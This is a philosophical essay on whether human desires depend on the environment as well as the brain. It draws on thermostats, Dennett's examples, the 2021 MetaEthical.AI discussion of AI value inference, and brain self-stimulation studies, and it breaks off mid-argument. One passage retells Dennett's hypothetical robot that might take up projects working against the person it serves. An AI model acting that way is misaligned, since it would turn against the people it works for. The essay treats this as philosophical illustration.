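# Holism about desires: how the content of human wants depends on the environment as well as the brain

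## What it means for a desire's content to depend on the environment

Holism about desires is the view that what a person wants depends on both their brain and the environment it interacts with. If the view is right, even a complete description of someone's brain could leave out a fact that helps determine what they want. Philosophers of mind usually call this view externalism about content, or anti-individualism, and they have argued over it since the 1970s, mostly using beliefs rather than desires as examples. Their opponents, the internalists, hold that whatever is inside a person determines what that person believes and wants.

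Philosophers still disagree about externalism. In a 2009 poll of philosophers by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, 51.1 per cent accepted externalism or leaned towards it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content*. Another 20 per cent favoured internalism, and the rest gave some other answer. The figures are old and the question concerned mental content in general, so they are weak evidence about desires in particular.

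### What a desire is for

A thirsty hiker wants a drink of water. The content of her desire is what she wants, namely that she drink some water. The desire's satisfaction conditions are the states of affairs that would fulfil it, here any in which she drinks water. Whether it is fulfilled does not depend on how she feels. A drug that stopped her thirst would remove the desire without fulfilling it, and a cup of gin that she mistook for water would not fulfil it even if she walked away happy.

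Mental states of different types can have the same content. The hiker may want to drink water, believe that she is about to drink it, or (if the stream looks foul) dread having to drink it. Beliefs and desires differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. Beliefs should match the world, whereas people act on their desires to make the world match them. If the hiker believes that her bottle is full and it is empty, her belief is wrong and she ought to give it up. If she wants a full bottle and it is empty, nothing is wrong with the desire, and the sensible thing is to fill the bottle.

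This difference is a problem for the theory that a mental state is about whatever normally causes it. The theory fits the belief that it is raining, which rain normally causes, but loss of body fluid causes the hiker's desire for water. To explain what a desire is for, we therefore have to consider, beyond its causes, what people do because of it.

### When two people want the same thing

To individuate desires is to settle whether they are the same or different. Two hikers who each want a drink of water have the same desire in the ordinary sense that their desires match in content, if we ignore that each wants the drink for herself. Externalists and internalists disagree about what it takes for contents to match.

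Externalists think that some facts about what people believe and want depend partly on things outside them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to the way a mark's being a mosquito bite depends on what caused it. A surgeon with fine enough instruments could make a mark on someone's arm that was internally identical to a mosquito bite, but it would not be one, because no mosquito made it. Even a thorough examination of the skin therefore cannot settle whether a mark is a mosquito bite.

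Philosophers state the point in terms of supervenience. A supervenes on B when there can be no difference in A without a difference in B. The pattern on a phone's screen supervenes on its pixels, since two screens with the same pixels lit in the same colours show the same pattern. But which person the screen shows does not supervene on the pixels, because photographs of two identical twins might match pixel for pixel and still be photographs of different people.

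Holism about desires is a claim that supervenience fails in this way. Two people could have identical brains and want different things. Write W(b, e) for what a person wants, given a total internal state b and an environment e. Internalists hold that, once b is given, the environment makes no further difference:

W(b, e₁) = W(b, e₂), for every b and every pair of environments e₁ and e₂.

In its minimal form, holism requires only one internal state b and two environments e₁ and e₂ for which W(b, e₁) ≠ W(b, e₂). The brain alone may still fix other desires, perhaps the desire that a headache stop. Holism is a claim about what is possible, so it can be true even if no two people's brains ever match exactly. A holist can also believe that the physical facts settle what everyone wants, provided that these include facts about the surroundings.

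The environment includes more than a person's immediate surroundings. Externalists have also pointed to the substances she has dealt with, the way other speakers of her language use their words, and the evolutionary past of her species. Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth story illustrates the first of these by imagining a planet much like ours with a different liquid in its rivers.

It is hard to say where the environment begins. Most contributors to the debate draw the line at the skin and count the whole body as internal. A claim about brains draws it at the skull, and a person could consistently hold that wants depend on the stomach and the glands as well as the brain, but on nothing further out. On that view, wants would not supervene on the brain, but the view would not be externalism as philosophers normally understand it. The usual thought experiments avoid this problem by making the two bodies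 match as well as the brains. More radically, Brie Gertler, whose 2012 argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, maintains that no way of separating internal from external properties correctly classifies every view that is clearly internalist or externalist, and that philosophers should drop the dispute for better-defined questions. Descartes, for example, is many people's model of an internalist, but he thought the mind was not physical, so a definition in terms of the body's physical properties doesn't cover his view. For desires and brains, the question is defined well enough to be worth asking whether a person could want something else if the brain and the rest of the body stayed exactly the same and only things outside the body changed.

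One reason to think that a desire's content depends on the environment comes from functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, whatever it is made of. Similarly, a device that catches mice is a mousetrap whether it is made of wood or plastic. Philosophers call this pattern of causes and effects the state's functional role. The hiker's desire for water is caused by loss of body fluid, combines with her belief that there is a stream ahead to make her walk faster, and ends when she drinks. This pattern involves both her brain and the stream. A functionalist who includes the stream in the role has a reason to be a holist, but one who limits the role to what happens within the body, from incoming nerve signals to outgoing muscle movements, can remain an internalist.

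### Wide and narrow content

Wide content is content that depends partly on the environment, so two people who are alike in every internal respect can differ in the wide content of their desires. Narrow content is content that any two internally identical people share. A change in the environment cannot alter it without changing the person internally.

Many philosophers respond to the externalist arguments by accepting that thoughts have wide content and adding that they also have narrow content. On this view, two internal duplicates can want the same thing in the narrow sense but different things in the wide sense. The disagreement is then about which kind of content matters for a given purpose, such as explaining what people do or working out what would be good for them.

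Some examples of wide content are too uncontroversial to count for much against internalism. Suppose the hiker wants to drink from the flask that her sister gave her. An internal duplicate who has never encountered that flask cannot want to drink from *it*. Philosophers call attitudes about a particular thing *de re*, and few dispute that they depend on that thing. Knowledge is another easy case, because nobody can know that it is raining unless it is raining. Wanting something doesn't require it to be true, since people want things that never come about. The contested cases are desires with a general content, such as wanting there to be water at the next hut, which are not about any particular flask or stream. If internal duplicates can differ in desires of that kind, internalism is hard to defend.

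### Claims that resemble holism about desires

Everyone in this debate agrees that people's surroundings, including advertising, poverty, fashion and hot weather, cause and change their desires. An internalist can compare desires with cancer. Radiation from outside may cause cancer, but having cancer is an internal physical state, and a person with exactly the same cells has it too, whatever produced them. Likewise, advertising works by altering the brain. If the internalist is right, an advertisement that left every neuron unchanged would not change what the viewer wants.

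Holists have a different kind of dependence in mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* describes contents as depending on items in the outside world "in a constitutive manner". A mosquito causes the mark on the arm, and having been caused by a mosquito is part of what makes the mark a mosquito bite. To tell the two kinds of dependence apart, one can hold the brain fixed and vary everything else. Causal influence on wants has to pass through the brain, so if a want's content can still differ, it depends on the environment constitutively.

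In "holism about desires", the whole is the brain plus its environment. The word can cause confusion because philosophers already use it for meaning holism, the view that the content of any one mental state depends on the person's other mental states. A chemist and a small child may both want water, but the chemist has hundreds of beliefs about water that the child lacks, so a strict meaning holist concludes that their desires differ at least slightly in content. All those further beliefs could be inside the head. Two people with identical brains might then share all their beliefs and desires, and meaning holism would give no reason to think that their wants differ. A philosopher can accept either view and reject the other.

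The extended mind thesis of Andy Clark and David Chalmers, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as a separate type of externalism, holds that parts of the world can be parts of a mind. On this view, if a man with a failing memory writes addresses in a notebook and relies on it as other people rely on recall, the notebook is part of the system that holds his beliefs. Holism about desires does not require the mind to extend into the world in this way. A mosquito bite is entirely on the arm, but it is a mosquito bite only because a mosquito caused it. Similarly, the hiker's desire can be entirely inside her head while the stream, which is not part of her mind, helps determine what the desire is for.

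### The 2021 exchange on LessWrong

The argument from functionalism to holism about desires appeared in this form in the comments on a post June Ku published on 29 April 2021 on LessWrong, a forum where AI is a major topic. The post presented a short talk on Ku's project MetaEthical.AI.

Ku wanted to define mathematically the goal that an ethical AI should pursue. An earlier outline from 2019, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, sets out the steps. The AI starts with a causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. Ku assumes a complete model and unlimited computing power. For each brain, the AI finds the decision algorithm that best fits the brain's causal workings. This algorithm describes the brain in terms of degrees of belief and preferences. The AI then works out what the algorithm would come to value if it made better decisions by its own standards.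 Finally, the AI combines the results for everyone with a social welfare function, a rule that turns many people's preferences into one ranking of outcomes.

A commenter suggested inferring preferences from all kinds of data about people instead of reading them from brains. Ku replied that such data might work in practice, but that the AI needed an accurate concept of what the data were a proxy for, and that a physical state counts as a desire when it plays the right role. The commenter then asked what that role could be, given that people's desires concern the real world and not just their own brain states. Using a thermostat as the model, the commenter argued that desires play their role in the interaction between the brain and its surroundings, so a functionalist ends up with "a sort of holism". This matters for a project like Ku's because, if the brain alone does not determine what a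 person wants, an AI could model every neuron correctly and still assign the person the wrong values and act on them.

Ku's AI would model the world as well as people's brains, but Ku and the commenter disagree about the stage at which the world becomes relevant. In the outline, the AI first describes each person's values in the brain's own terms, and only then works out what those terms refer to, so that it can compare different people's preferences. Ku accepted that reference depends on the world but argued that another part of meaning does not. Elsewhere in the thread, when asked how far status games shape people's moral opinions, Ku replied that they are one causal influence among others and that the method screens out such distortions. Even if this screening worked, it would only remove unwanted influences on a person's values. It would not answer the holist, who doubts that the brain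 alone determines what those values are.

The commenter's examples mix two claims. The thermostat illustrates a constitutive claim, about what makes it true that someone wants something. The superintelligence example illustrates an evidential claim, about what an observer needs in order to find out what someone wants. In that example, a newly built superintelligence draws different conclusions about what humans value depending on the setting in which it meets them. An internalist can accept this and reply that, if the brains are the same in both settings, the observer is wrong in at least one of them.

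## The argument from what a desire does in the world

The commenter on LessWrong went from functionalism to holism in a few sentences. Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An internal state is a desire for X, and not for something else, because of its functional role.
2. The part of the role that settles this includes effects outside the skull.
3. The same internal organisation could operate in different surroundings, where the state's outside effects differ enough to make it a desire for something else.
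4. Therefore two people with identical brains could want different things.

The conclusion follows, so an internalist has to reject at least one premise. Here "outside the skull" means outside the body as well.

### Thermostats and their wiring

Suppose a thermostat's only working part is a metal strip that bends with the temperature and closes a switch whenever the room is below 20 degrees. On a winter day, the switch is connected to a heater and the room is at 17 degrees. The heater runs until the room reaches 20, then starts again when the room cools a little. If someone opens a window and the room drops to 15, the heater warms it back to 20. It is natural to say, at least as a manner of speaking, that the thermostat's goal is a room at 20 degrees.

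The same switch could instead control an air conditioner, on a day when it is 30 degrees outside. If the room is at 19 degrees, the switch is closed and the air conditioner runs. The switch stays closed as the room cools, so the cooling continues until the machine reaches its limit, at 15 degrees, say. If the room starts at 21, the switch is open and the room warms towards 30. The heater brings the room back to 20 after a disturbance, but with the air conditioner, a change of one degree either way sends the room towards 15 or 30. The strip bends in the same way in both rooms. An engineer who examined only the thermostat could find out exactly when the switch closes, but not what temperature, if any, it keeps a room at.

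If two of these thermostats share a room and both run heaters, their goals agree, because below 20 degrees both heat the room and above 20 neither does. If one runs an air conditioner instead, their goals conflict, because at 19 degrees one heats the room while the other cools it, even though their switches have not changed. Thermostats with opposite switches can also cooperate. If one switch closes below 20 and runs a heater, and the other closes above 20 and runs an air conditioner, the switches react in opposite ways to every temperature, but together the thermostats keep the room near 20 all year. We therefore cannot tell whether the goals conflict by comparing only the switches.

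If people are like this, comparing two people's brains would not reveal whether their desires conflict either. But few philosophers think that a thermostat literally wants anything. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, defends attributing wants where doing so unifies behaviour that no mechanical explanation unifies. An animal looks for food in many ways, prompted by many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours. By that test, there is very little reason to say that an ordinary thermostat has wants, since the bending of one strip explains every closing of the switch. The thermostat shows how outside effects could determine a goal, but whether they determine what people want depends on the argument's premises.

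### Effects that count and effects that do not

The first premise is functionalism applied to content. *Semantics, conceptual role* (Block 1998) describes functionalists as holding that a state's role in a creature's psychology also determines its particular content. The role includes what the state would do as well as what it does. The thirsty hiker's desire for water would make her turn back if she learned that the stream was dry, even if she never learns it.

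Some philosophers reject the argument's first step, that a thought's role gives it its meaning. John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. The man gives sensible answers in Chinese but understands none of them, so Searle concluded that playing the right role is not enough for understanding. Functionalists usually reply that the man is only part of a larger system, which understands as a whole. If Searle is right, something other than a thought's role gives it its meaning, and the argument for holism fails.

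Even a committed functionalist has to exclude some of a state's effects from its content. Happy thoughts may strengthen the immune system, as Block notes, but they are not about that effect. Similarly, the hiker's desire for water causes her boots to wear down, but she does not want worn boots.

Mistakes are harder to exclude. If she picks up a cup of gin because it looks like water, her desire has led her to gin. If a desire were for everything it leads to, hers would be for water or gin, and the gin would fulfil it. Some philosophers hope to describe an idealised role that leaves out errors, much as the law of free fall leaves out friction. The thermostat on the air conditioner presents the same problem. Its actual effects are compatible with the goal of getting the room away from 20 degrees, but also with the goal of getting it to 20 if an electrician has connected the thermostat to the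 wrong machine.

### Short-arm and long-arm roles

Many functionalists would object to the second premise. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, introduced the terms for this dispute while criticising Gilbert Harman. Harman held that something is the concept of red partly because of its involvement in perceiving red objects in the external world, and the concept of danger partly because of how it affects action. Block called such roles "long-armed". His own "short-armed" roles begin with the stimulation of the sense organs and end with bodily movements, or even with signals leaving the motor cortex, so that a brain without a body could have them. The thermostat's short-armed role is to close its switch below 20 degrees, while its long-armed role includes the heater and the warming room.

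If only short-arm roles count, identical brains have identical desires wherever they are, but it is then hard to say what the desires are for. A rule linking a temperature reading to a switch position gives no reason to call 20 degrees the goal. Ku suggested that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states, but this does not solve the short-arm view's problem with the thermostat, because whether closing the switch moves the sensor's reading towards 20 or away from it depends on the heater or air conditioner, which is outside the thermostat.

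A short-arm functionalist has a better answer for a person than for a thermostat, because a person has much more going on inside her. The functionalist can say that the hiker's desire is for whatever expected outcome moves her to act. But her beliefs have content too, and something must explain why they are about water. An explanation that mentions only inner states relates them to one another but not to any water in the world. Jerry Fodor made a similar complaint about theories of meaning modelled on computers. On such a theory, the meaning of "Napoleon won at Waterloo" might as well be a set of instructions for finding that sentence in the New York Public Library, which would lead a reader only to more words.

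Block avoids the problem by dividing meaning into two factors. The short-arm role supplies narrow content, and a separate theory of reference connects the thought with the world. He doubts that Harman's single long-arm role offers anything different. Without the part that lies outside the skin, it is a short-arm role, and if that outside part is just a familiar theory of reference, the two philosophers disagree only about words. Both views allow the environment to help settle what the hiker's desire refers to. Block's view adds narrow content, which does not depend on the environment, so on his view holism is true of only one of the two kinds of content.

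Long-arm roles also need to be limited to normal connections. A traveller from Earth might land on a planet with a different liquid in its seas and radio home that she is surrounded by water. If the role depended on her present connections, her message would be true, because her senses and movements now engage with the local liquid. Harman agreed with Putnam that it is false, so he counted the connections that are normal for her. By the same rule, an hour of faulty wiring would not change a thermostat's goal. The rule also makes the holist's task harder, because moving someone to a new place does not automatically change what she wants. A convincing example needs two people whose brains match and whose normal surroundings differ.

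Fodor had a more general reason for ignoring the surroundings. Scientists, he argued, classify things by their causal powers, and two things have the same powers if they would have the same effects in every situation the laws of nature permit. He imagined calling every particle in the universe an H-particle while a certain dime lies heads up and a T-particle while it lies tails up. Turning over the coin would reclassify every particle without changing its causal powers, so the categories would be useless to physicists. The thermostats have the same powers in Fodor's sense, because the one that heats its room would cool it if someone connected it to an air conditioner.

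Frances Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*, rejects this argument. She thinks science can classify things by their relations to their surroundings, and she faults H-particles because they explain nothing that ordinary physics leaves unexplained. But she also rejects the reverse inference, from different effects to different mental states, and the holist needs some version of that inference. She imagines two physically identical answering machines that play the same sounds. One, designed for the singles market, plays the message "I love you". The other, at the Isle of View Hotel, plays the name "Isle of View". The messages differ, but she argues that this is no reason to think the machines' internal states differ.

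So even if two people with identical brains bring about different things, it does not follow that they want different things. The holist has to show that a difference in desires explains the results better than a difference in surroundings would. With the thermostats, the surroundings seem to explain everything. *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (1999) argues that psychology can describe what it explains widely and still classify the explanatory states narrowly. A psychologist could describe the hiker as reaching water and still explain this by states that an internal duplicate would share.

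The holist may reply that attributing a desire not only explains behaviour but also specifies what would fulfil the desire, which is usually something in the world. But a desire can be about the world even if its content depends only on the brain. Suppose a clue card in a treasure hunt reads "the oldest oak in the park". Which tree it picks out depends on the park, but the condition the tree has to meet is written on the card. Internalists can say that desires work the same way. The holist will then ask what gives the inner clue its meaning, since the words on the card have meaning only because English speakers use them in certain ways. The second premise is a plausible answer, but it needs more support than the fact that people want things outside their heads.

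### How many surroundings could one brain fit?

The third premise is easy to accept for thermostats. Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, points out that an engineer could attach a thermostat's control mechanism to other devices to regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagines giving the thermostat an eye that can recognise people huddled and shivering, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December. It also chooses its own fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition makes the device less suitable for running a train and, Dennett writes, makes it harder to change its links to the world "without changing the organization of the system itself". If someone moved it to a new environment, it would detect the change and go into a different state.

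On this account, the thermostat is a misleading guide to people, because the devices that are easiest to reconnect have the weakest claim to have wants. Humans have so many connections with the world that, in Dennett's view, almost no substitution is possible.

Dennett's wording is still compatible with the premise. He says that substitution gets harder, and that for rich enough systems a single interpretation is "practically (but never in principle)" forced on us. He also grants that a thought experiment can supply the replacement surroundings, which is all that holism in its minimal form needs. He even agrees that the brain alone does not settle what a belief is about. When a man believes that the boiler is on, facts about where he actually is determine that his belief concerns the boiler in his own cellar.

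If the two environments must seem nearly identical to the person, the holist can claim only limited differences between the desires of identical brains. Two such brains could want different liquids that the person can't tell apart, but they could hardly want opposite things, as the thermostats seem to. For their desires to differ more, something would have to keep the brains from noticing the difference between the environments, such as a machine that fed them false signals.

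A brief match is much easier to arrange. Someone could carry a sleeping hiker to a completely different planet, and her brain might stay just as it would have been at home until she woke. But by Harman's rule about normal connections, her wants would still depend on the surroundings she had left. The holist needs the match to last until the new surroundings become the normal ones, which Dennett thinks is very hard to achieve.

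### A coin machine in Panama

Another of Dennett's machines comes closer to what the holist needs, because nothing inside it changes when it moves. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) describes an American drinks machine that enters an internal state, Q, to register a US quarter. It also mistakenly enters Q when given certain metal slugs or the quarter-balboas that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984, because American mints struck those coins from the same stock as US quarters. If someone ships the machine to Panama and puts it to work there, it enters the same physical state when it accepts a coin, but quarter-balboas are now the right coins and US quarters count as slugs.

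According to Dennett, moving the machine to Panama does not by itself change what its acceptance of a coin means. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the machine because it can detect quarter-balboas, it is correct the first time it accepts one, even if nobody has reset the counter recording its ten years of American service. If it arrived in Panama by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, though someone may soon notice that it is useful and give it the job.

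This also helps with the thermostat on the air conditioner. If an electrician crossed the wires, it is a heating thermostat installed wrongly. If a physics teacher set it up to demonstrate an unstable system, its job is to drive the room away from 20 degrees. The switch, the air conditioner and the temperatures could be the same in both cases, so the goal depends on something outside the thermostat other than its present effects. The second premise should therefore allow a state's role to include how it came to have its job. A holist about people then needs something that gives their states jobs, as the buyer did for the coin machine, and the usual candidate is natural selection.

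Fodor told Dennett that vending machines were irrelevant. He held that artefacts have only derived intentionality, meaning that their states are about things only because of how people use them, whereas human thoughts are about things in their own right. If he is right, we can't use the coin machine to learn about human wants.

Dennett replies with a story about someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and sleeps in a capsule until 2401. She leaves a giant robot to carry the capsule, find energy and avoid danger. The robot has to make its own plans for four hundred years, and it may form alliances with other robots or even take up projects that work against her. By Fodor's standard, the robot's states still have only derived meaning, because an engineer built it to serve her. Dennett argues that human thoughts then have only derived meaning too, because human beings are, in Richard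 Dawkins's description, survival machines that natural selection produced for the benefit of their genes.

One objection is that natural selection has no purposes from which a desire could get its content. Dennett accepts that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing. He concludes that when the evidence equally supports two accounts of what something is for, there is no further fact about which is right. This is awkward for a holist who wants the environment to determine whatever content the brain does not. In the notation used earlier, W(b, e) may sometimes have no definite value, however much of the environment e includes.

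### What an observer concludes and what a person wants

In one of the commenter's other two examples, which are both about people, a superintelligence first meets a wireheaded human, someone who gets reward from direct stimulation of the brain's reward circuits, and concludes that humans value pleasurable brain states. In the other, it first meets humans in their ancestral environment, where their motivational systems evolved, and concludes that they value nutritious food or healthy babies. The commenter adds that the brains are basically the same and only the world around them is different.

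By themselves, these examples support only the evidential claim, because an observer who knows a brain in one setting may get its owner's values wrong even if those values are the same in every setting. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee, and coffee to nothing. She orders coffee every morning in a café that has run out of tea, and tea in the café across the road. Someone who watched her in only one café might well be wrong about her favourite drink, but her preferences are the same in both. Likewise, people might want both pleasure and healthy children, and the electrode might offer them one without the other. Formal results on how far behaviour leaves such questions open are discussed later.

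The examples can support the constitutive claim only if the brains match exactly. If they are only "basically the same", a small difference between them could account for the difference in desires, and an electrode that changes a brain's activity has already changed its internal state. The superintelligence must also be right both times, so that what would fulfil one person's desire would leave the other's unfulfilled. Finally, the holist must explain why the difference lies in what the two people want rather than in what their surroundings let them get.

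The constitutive claim could also be true without causing any trouble for an observer. If wants depend on both the brain and the environment, a superintelligence that could examine both might have all the information it needed to identify them.

### The intentional stance

The gap between the two claims is smaller on Dennett's own theory of what it is to have beliefs and desires. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one uses its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what it was built to do, as people do when they set an alarm clock without knowing how it works. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires. For people,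 the basic desires include survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain.

Most philosophers would agree that interpreting someone's behaviour in the way that best predicts it is useful for finding out what they think. Dennett makes the stronger claim that believing something is nothing more than having that belief in the most predictive interpretation of one's behaviour, and he treats desires as part of the same interpretation. The interpretation must also predict something we didn't already know. Saying that a lectern wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world correctly predicts that it will stay put, but everyone knew that without attributing a desire to it.

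Dennett denies that this makes desires depend on the observer, though it may seem to. He imagines Martians who can calculate the movements of every particle on Wall Street. They predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he phones in an order for 500 General Motors shares, without thinking of him as wanting anything. In Dennett's view they miss something real. The broker could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market, and only someone who sees it as an order for shares can see what those ways have in common. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work doesn't depend on them.

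On this view, the evidence for the best interpretation cannot be completely misleading about what someone wants, but a particular observer can still be wrong. A superintelligence that had met only one wireheaded human would make poor predictions as soon as someone switched off the current. Dennett also says that when two interpretations work about equally well, and better than any other, the person does not definitely have the desires in one rather than those in the other. He thinks that such radical conflicts between interpretations hardly ever arise in practice for creatures as complex as human beings.

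The intentional stance does not settle whether holism is true, because it leaves open how much behaviour an interpretation has to predict. If the best interpretation must predict what a brain would do in every possible setting, it must cover both life with the electrode and life in the ancestral environment, so identical brains have identical desires. If it only has to work in the person's normal surroundings, identical brains could have different desires. Only the second option gives the simple thermostat a goal, because the only thing true of it however it is wired is that its switch closes below 20 degrees. Dennett starts from a system's place in the world and its purpose, which favours the second option. But if he is right that a human brain could keep its organisation in very few different surroundings, the two options will rarely give different answers about people.

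## The wireheading case

In the thread under Ku's 2021 post *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, the commenter imagines a superintelligence that concludes from one wireheaded human that humans value pleasurable brain states. Whether this supports holism depends partly on what the wireheaded person wants. Suppose a woman used to spend her time with her children and in her garden. A surgeon then put an electrode into her brain's reward circuits and gave her a button that switches on the current. Now she presses the button all day and neglects her children and her garden.

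She may now want the stimulation itself. If so, the observer is right about her, even if not about humans in general. If her brain is also the same as it was before the operation, her wants have changed without a change in her brain. Holists think this is possible, but internalists disagree.

But she may still want her children to do well and her garden to grow, even though the button keeps her from acting on those wants. In that case the observer is wrong about her. Her wants haven't changed, so they are not evidence that the environment helps determine them. They are not evidence against it either, since a holist who counts only normal connections with the world, as Harman did, would expect her wants to depend on the life she led before the operation.

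There may also be no definite fact about what she wants now. This would help the holist, because if she had definite wants before the operation and her brain is the same, then something outside her brain made the difference. An internalist would have to reply that her wants were never definite or that her brain has changed.

So the case supports holism only if the electrode leaves her brain as it was. Experiments on brain stimulation give reasons to doubt this and also make it less certain that the stimulation is pleasant.

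### Rats that pressed for current

James Olds discovered self-stimulation in the 1950s because an electrode missed its target. *James Olds*, a memoir by Thompson (1999), reprints Olds's own account. A rat kept going back to the corner of a box where Olds had sent a mild current into its brain. He then withheld its food for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with mash in both arms. It received the current halfway along the right arm. The rat learned to go to that point and stopped there every time, without going on to the food.

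*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported the first experiments in which rats pressed a lever to send electric current into their own brains. Four of the rats had electrodes in the septal area, deep in the front half of the brain. According to the revision site SimpleStudy, these four spent 75 to 92 per cent of their time pressing the lever while it worked, and 6 to 21 per cent after the experimenters disconnected it.

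Olds (1958) reports in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* that when the pedal delivered no current, a rat stepped on it about 25 times in its first hour in the box and five times an hour or less after that. With an electrode in the best place, rats pressed as often as 7,000 times an hour. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. When rats had to cross an electrified grid to reach the next pedal, well-fed rats put up with far more painful shocks to their feet for brain stimulation than hungry rats did for food.

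To test whether the pressing was just a compulsion caused by being shut in a small box, Olds had rats run a maze with the pedal at the end. They learned the maze almost as fast as rats that ran for food. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on the first day, about 50 on the second, 30 on the third and 12 on the fourth. The rats had received no current that day before these runs, so they were not just reacting to the last pulse. By Bennett's test, this is fairly good evidence that they wanted something, because running a maze, crossing a painful grid and pressing a pedal have little in common except that they lead to the current.

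Still, it would be a strange sort of want, because the urge to press seems to be strongest just after a pulse, whereas hunger usually grows the longer an animal goes without food. When Olds switched off the current, one rat pressed the lever about seven times and went to sleep. A single free pulse started it pressing again, which *Dopamine and Beyond*, a 2022 review, calls the priming effect.

### Heath's patients

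Robert Heath, a psychiatrist in New Orleans, began putting electrodes into patients' brains around the same time. In 1964 he reported that stimulating the septal region had sexually aroused 54 patients to varying degrees. *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes* states that none of them reached orgasm, and that researchers disagree about whether this kind of stimulation gives pleasure or only a craving for more of it.

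Two of Heath's patients show why it is hard to tell. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), Heath described a man with narcolepsy who carried a device with three buttons connected to different parts of his brain. He mostly pressed the septal button. He said it felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could never get there, which was why he sometimes pressed it frantically. In 1972 Charles Moan and Heath reported on a young gay man, known as B-19, whom they were trying to make heterosexual. He pressed his button up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when they disconnected him. Moan and Heath described him as euphoric. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has since questioned this, because the report shows much more clearly that B-19 wanted to press the button, and wanted sex, than that he enjoyed the current.

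A later patient stimulated herself even more compulsively. *Compulsive Thalamic Self-Stimulation* (Russell Portenoy and colleagues, 1986) describes a woman with chronic pain whose thalamic electrode also gave her erotic sensations. At worst, she used the stimulator all day, stopped washing, neglected her family and developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial. Several times she begged her family to limit her access to it, and each time she soon demanded it back.

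Other patients have clearly found stimulation pleasant. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* reports that weak septal stimulation relieved pain, while stronger currents made people feel well and relaxed, although another surgeon's patients had flushing and nausea. *Rewiring reward in addiction*, a systematic review from July 2026, describes heroin-dependent patients who felt intense euphoria when surgeons stimulated their brains during an operation. They found it similar to the euphoria from heroin. *The Heart Asks Pleasure First*, a 2022 paper, argues that the medial forebrain bundle, a pathway often linked with the pursuit of rewards, also helps to maintain well-being. It draws on more than 75 patients who had electrodes in this pathway as an experimental treatment for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder.

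These surgeons stimulated different parts of the brain, and in rats at least, the effect depends heavily on the location. Of 76 electrodes that Olds placed across the rat brain, 36 made the animal seek the current, 11 made it avoid the current and the rest did neither. Some of Heath's patients may therefore have felt real pleasure while others felt mostly craving, but his reports are not detailed enough to show which.

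### Wanting without liking

In the 1980s, most researchers thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the reward circuits, produced pleasure, and the idea remained popular long afterwards. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the evidence that gradually changed many of their minds. Rats, like babies, lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. Berridge and his colleagues destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they still licked their lips normally when the researchers put a sweet liquid in their mouths. Increasing dopamine activity made rats pursue food more without making them like it more. Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine produces "wanting",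 their term for an urge that cues can trigger, but not liking.

The findings in people are similar. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, gave milkshakes normal ratings even when they were too apathetic to pursue such things. Pleasure seems to depend more on the brain's opioids. Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger (2018), in *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, gave people a drug that blocks opioid receptors. The drug reduced the pleasure they got from erotic pictures. It also reduced activity in their reward circuits when they saw the pictures, but not while they waited for them.

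Pallikaras and Shizgal (2022), in *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, argue that an electrode in the medial forebrain bundle mostly excites fibres that do not use dopamine, so we can't assume that the stimulation simply raised dopamine in Olds's rats. But the separation of "wanting" from liking is enough to show that the superintelligence could make a further mistake by concluding that the woman with the button wants pleasure. Even if she does want the stimulation, she may be getting very little pleasure from it.

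It also makes what she wants less clear. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* points out that Berridge and Robinson distinguish "wanting" from wanting in the ordinary sense, which has a goal the person could state. A person can have one without the other. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said that both buttons gave them a placebo and often insisted that they had tried the two equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Their behaviour suggests that they wanted the cocaine, even though what they said suggests that they had no preference.

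Portenoy's patient did know what she was pressing for, and she wanted to be stopped. She resembles the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who wants a drug and wishes he did not. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* discusses Frankfurt's addict alongside patients who began to gamble or steal after doctors implanted electrodes. On this view, the woman with the button can want the stimulation and still want everything she wanted before. If a superintelligence only watched her press the button, it would notice the new desire but not the older ones.

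### Are the two brains "basically the same"?

The current changes the state of the woman's brain, but the holist may reply that the current is just an unusual input, and that only the way her brain is organised needs to match. The electrode would then be like a new sense organ, and the current would come from her environment even though the electrode delivers it inside her skull.

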